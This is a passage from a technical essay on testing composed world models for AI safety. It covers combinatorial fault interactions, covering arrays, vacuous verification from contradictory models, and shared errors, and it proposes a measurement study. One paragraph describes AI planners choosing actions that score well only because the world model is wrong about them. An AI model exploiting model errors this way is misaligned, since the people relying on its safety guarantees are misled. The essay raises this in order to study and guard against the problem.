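The evidence that faults involve small combinations of components comes almost entirely from complete systems. Each test in a covering array runs the whole program, so it exercises many small groups of settings alongside everything else. If 50 components are optional, ten tests can cover all pairs of settings, with an average of 25 components turned on in each. A test with 25 turned on includes 300 pairs and 2,300 triples of components.

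Checking two components on their own tests only that pair, so a team could run all 1,225 such checks without ever putting three components in the same model. If on-off settings combine roughly at random, there is about a 74 percent chance that at least one of the ten whole-system tests includes any particular three components together.

Checking a subset in isolation may miss even a failure of degree 2. When two settings caused a failure in NIST's data, the rest of the system was also running. Two components tested outside the full system may never receive the inputs that make them fail.

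Isolated checks do have advantages. A pair may be small enough to examine in every case or prove correct. A failure is easy to trace, and nothing else in the model can mask it. The team can also reuse the result in every world model that contains the same pair.

The difficulty is how fast the number of larger groups grows. The table assumes that each check takes one minute of computing.

| Components in each group | Groups in a library of 50 | Groups for every pair | Computing time |
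|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 19,600 | 16 | 14 days |
| 4 | 230,300 | 188 | 160 days |
| 6 | 15,890,700 | 12,972 | 30 years |

Let p₂ be the average number of faults per pair that need exactly those two components, and p₃ the average number per triple that need all three. In a library of n components, the expected numbers of faults are p₂ × n(n − 1)/2 and p₃ × n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Dividing the second by the first gives

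expected three-way faults / expected two-way faults = (n − 2)/3 × p₃/p₂.

For n = 50 the first term is 16, so three-way faults outnumber two-way faults if the fault rate among pairs is less than 16 times the rate among triples. If 2 percent of pairs and 0.2 percent of triples are faulty, the library has about 25 two-way faults and 39 three-way faults. A team that repaired every faulty pair would fix fewer than half of these faults.

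The Drupal data allow a rough estimate of the real ratio. Sánchez and colleagues found 132 faults between two modules and 25 between three, among 47 modules. There was one fault for every 8 pairs and one for every 650 triples, so a triple was about 79 times less likely to have one. If those rates held in a larger library, three-way faults would be as common as two-way faults at about 240 modules. But the researchers probably undercounted interactions, and a triple may be harder to recognise in a bug report than a pair.

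The rates would probably also fall as a library grew, because most components would have nothing to do with one another. Suppose each of 50 components connects directly to four others, and no three are all connected to each other. There are then 100 connected pairs and 300 connected triples, and that ratio stays the same as the library grows. A designer who keeps connections few can therefore cover a much larger share of the interactions with small checks. This works only if the components affect one another solely through their connections. Fifty components that draw on one error budget interact even if they never exchange data.

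### Finding bugs, estimating a rate and proving safety

Checking small groups of components is a good way to find bugs. Faults between two modules or two systems are common in the software researchers have studied, and there is little reason to expect world models to avoid them. A team that checked all 1,225 pairs would probably find faults worth repairing.

Estimating how many faults remain requires a random sample. Suppose a team checks 3,000 of the 19,600 triples at random and finds no fault. At 95 percent confidence, the library could still contain up to about 18 faulty triples. That is about one triple in a thousand, but a world model that uses all 50 components would contain every faulty triple. Sampling complete world models of the kind people will build is more useful. If 300 of these show no failure, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate for such models below about 1 percent.

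Even this figure may not apply once an AI system plans with the model. A planner searches for actions that score well, and an action can score well because the model is wrong about it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for safety specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a system optimises against it. A world model that is wrong in one out of 1,000 random situations could be wrong much more often in the situations a planner chooses.

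Checking small subsets cannot prove that a composite is safe unless a theorem, such as Helly's or a cutoff result, limits the size of the smallest failing group. This holds even if each subset is proved safe rather than tested. A team could prove that every pair of components stays within the shared error budget, but the ten components together would still exceed it. Proof by contract avoids the problem because the wiring certificate covers all the components at once.

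### Faults that are special to models

Models can rest on assumptions that contradict one another. Suppose the rainfall and river models together imply that at least 60 cubic metres of water per second will enter the reservoir. The gate model limits the outflow to 50. The reservoir model, built for the dry season, assumes a constant water level, so inflow must equal outflow. Any two of these conditions can hold at once, but all three cannot.

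The composite then has no possible behaviour. A verifier that looks for a behaviour in which the dam overflows will find none, and may report this as a proof of safety. Incompatible parts tend to crash ordinary software, but here they make the specification easier to satisfy. The verifier should therefore also have to produce at least one possible behaviour for each situation of interest, including floods, since the contradiction may arise only during a flood.

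Models may also work at different scales. Suppose the rainfall model predicts 48 millimetres in a day, and the drains can carry away 10 millimetres an hour. If the rain falls evenly, it comes to 2 millimetres an hour and the town stays dry. If it all falls in one hour, the town floods, even though the daily total and the drain model are both correct. Checking the two models together will reveal the fault only if the oracle includes hourly rain.

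In its call, ARIA asks for a language for stating how a coarse model relates to a detailed one. One such relation is sound abstraction, where the coarse model allows everything the detailed model can do. A sound daily rainfall model would give the drain model a range of up to 48 millimetres for any one hour, and the verifier would then find the flood. A composite of sound models still allows every real behaviour. But it also accumulates behaviours that could not really happen, and a composite of many such models may allow so many that nobody can prove any useful action safe.

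The hardest fault to detect is an error that several models share. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². For example, if two flood detectors each miss one flood in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same flood about one time in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a cause that affects both detectors, both will miss about one flood in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

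Comparing models with one another reveals only their disagreements. If modellers fitted all 50 components to the same 30 dry years, every pair, every triple and the whole composite may agree and still be wrong about a wet year. Checking larger groups would not reveal this fault, which only outside evidence can expose. ARIA's revised thesis includes monitoring at run time, which checks whether new observations fit the model. This helps if the first sign of trouble comes early enough for someone to act on it.

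Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, among other approaches, having AI systems write the components. This could make shared errors more common, because two components written by the same language model are hardly independent.

### Combinatorial tests of machine learning

Testers of machine-learning systems have tested combinations for several years, but the things they combine are rarely components. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one method that combines neuron activations, another that combines the labels in an image, and a third that combines regions of a network's internal map of its inputs.

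Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, described each image of a handwritten digit by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region in such a map. They looked for rotated test images with a pair of values that never occurred together in the training images. When they rotated the digits by 45 degrees, the classifier recognised 18 percent of the images with a new pair and 49 percent of the others. The correlation between coverage and accuracy disappeared when they left out the map region, so the result depended heavily on the choice of factors. They used only pairs and measured accuracy rather than how many factors each error needed.

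Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) compared small and large groups more directly in *TestifAI*. They applied up to four kinds of change to images or sentences, such as blur, brightness and zoom, each at several strengths. Three kinds of change at six strengths, including zero, give 216 combinations, of which 91 involve at most two changes. They trained a simple statistical model on the results for those 91 and used it to predict the results for the other 125. Over five tasks, the error in predicted average accuracy was below 7 percent for combinations of three and four changes. For the harshest combinations of three, the largest error was 11 percentage points.

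Setting the other changes to zero is much like checking a small group of components alone, so this result is encouraging for estimating average performance from small groups. It is much less encouraging for a safety guarantee, which may concern events thousands of times rarer than an error of 7 percent. Arif and colleagues also consider it likely that three changes act independently if every two of them do, but the parity failures described earlier are a standard exception.

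In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) looked at individual failures instead of averages. They gave four AI models 1,500 questions about images and altered the image, the wording of the question, or both. They used five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change, each at four strengths, which makes 40 single changes and 400 pairs of an image change with a text change. The models gave 2.6 million answers.

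Among the questions that had passed every single-change test, the two Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 percent of the combined tests, but the failures were spread over 26 to 29 percent of those questions. In one example, the model answered correctly when the researchers either slightly blurred the image or altered a few letters of the question alone, but with both changes it answered "Brown" instead of "Black". The same question passed all 25 tests that combined two changes at full strength.

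The researchers also tried pairwise covering arrays with 25 tests, treating the kind and the strength of each change as four separate factors. On average, these arrays found a failure in 53 percent of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57 percent for the other. Testing the strongest changes first found a failure in 65 and 68 percent of them with the same number of tests.

These figures also bear on interaction degree, because a pairwise array always triggers any failure that needs only two of the four factors. The least effective of the 64 arrays missed 59 percent of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 53 percent for the other. At least that many of the affected questions must therefore fail only when three or four factors have particular values. Yet each of these failures also involves just two changes, one to the image and one to the text, so the degree depends on whether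 one counts factors or changes, as it did with threads and operations.

Wan and Wang also found signs that different models tend to fail under the same conditions. When they ordered the tests by how often the other three models had failed them, the first 25 tests revealed a failure in 80 percent of the affected questions for both Qwen models, almost as many as when they used each model's own record. This doesn't show that the models give the same wrong answers, but it is a reason to doubt that models from different developers fail independently.

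*STELLAR* (2026) compares a search for failures in language-model applications with tests based on combinations of four features. It groups similar failures and measures how many groups each method reaches, so it too does not count how many features each failure needs.

*PoE-World* (2025) comes closest to a composed world model. Its system takes a brief demonstration of an Atari game and writes many small programs, each of which predicts part of what happens next. It combines the programs as a "product of experts", multiplying the probabilities they assign to each outcome and rescaling the products to add up to one. The resulting models are good enough for planning in complex games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

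Multiplying the predictions of correct programs can create a composition fault. Suppose two programs have learned the same fact, and each correctly gives a 90 percent chance that a ball will bounce. An unweighted product gives 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99 percent, which is overconfident because it counts the same evidence twice. How often such faults occur in practice and how many programs they involve are separate questions from how well the whole model supports planning. Nobody seems to have published a distribution of interaction degrees for any composed world model.

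### A study that would measure it

Researchers could measure this distribution with a library in which every component has two versions, a simple one and a detailed reference. A world model made entirely of reference versions would serve as the oracle. Each component would be an on-off factor, with the simple version as "on" and the reference as "off", so nobody would need to invent a substitute for a missing part. A composition fault would occur when each simple version works with references for all the other components, but some group of simple versions fails together. The fault's interaction degree would be the size of the smallest such group.

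With 12 components there are 4,096 possible world models. Running each in 100 scenarios would take 409,600 runs, less than a sixth of the number of answers that Wan and Wang collected. As in their study, a complete set of results would let researchers work out what any smaller set of tests would have missed. They could then compare isolated pairs, covering arrays and contracts, using the same number of runs for each.

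A library of 50 components would require random sampling. For each failure, the researchers would swap simple versions for references one at a time, keeping each swap that left the failure in place, until any further swap would remove it. Every remaining simple version would then be necessary for the failure, but a different order of swaps could leave a smaller group. If six components remained, testing their 62 smaller groups would show whether any of those also failed.

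The library should contain both natural faults, which its authors made by accident, and faults that other people planted at known degrees. The planted faults would show what share the procedure misses at each degree. Suppose it finds 45 of 50 planted faults of degree 2, but only 10 of 50 of degree 6. If it also finds 36 natural faults of degree 2 and two of degree 6, the best estimates of the true numbers of natural faults are 40 and 10. Counts based on bug reports can't be corrected this way. The correction would be reliable only if the planted faults were about as hard to find as natural ones of the same degree, so they should include contradictory assumptions, mismatched scales, shared budgets and feedback loops.

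Repeating the study with 10, 20 and 50 components would show how p₃/p₂ changes as a library grows. If triples in the 50-component library were 100 times less likely than pairs to be faulty, two-way faults would outnumber three-way faults by about six to one. If triples were only five times less likely to be faulty, three-way faults would be about three times as common as two-way faults.

Several teams should write the components independently, since a single author might repeat a mistake throughout. Even then, the study would miss any error that the simple versions share with the references. To find such errors, the researchers would need to model something they can measure, such as the heating of a real building, and compare the predictions with thermometer readings.
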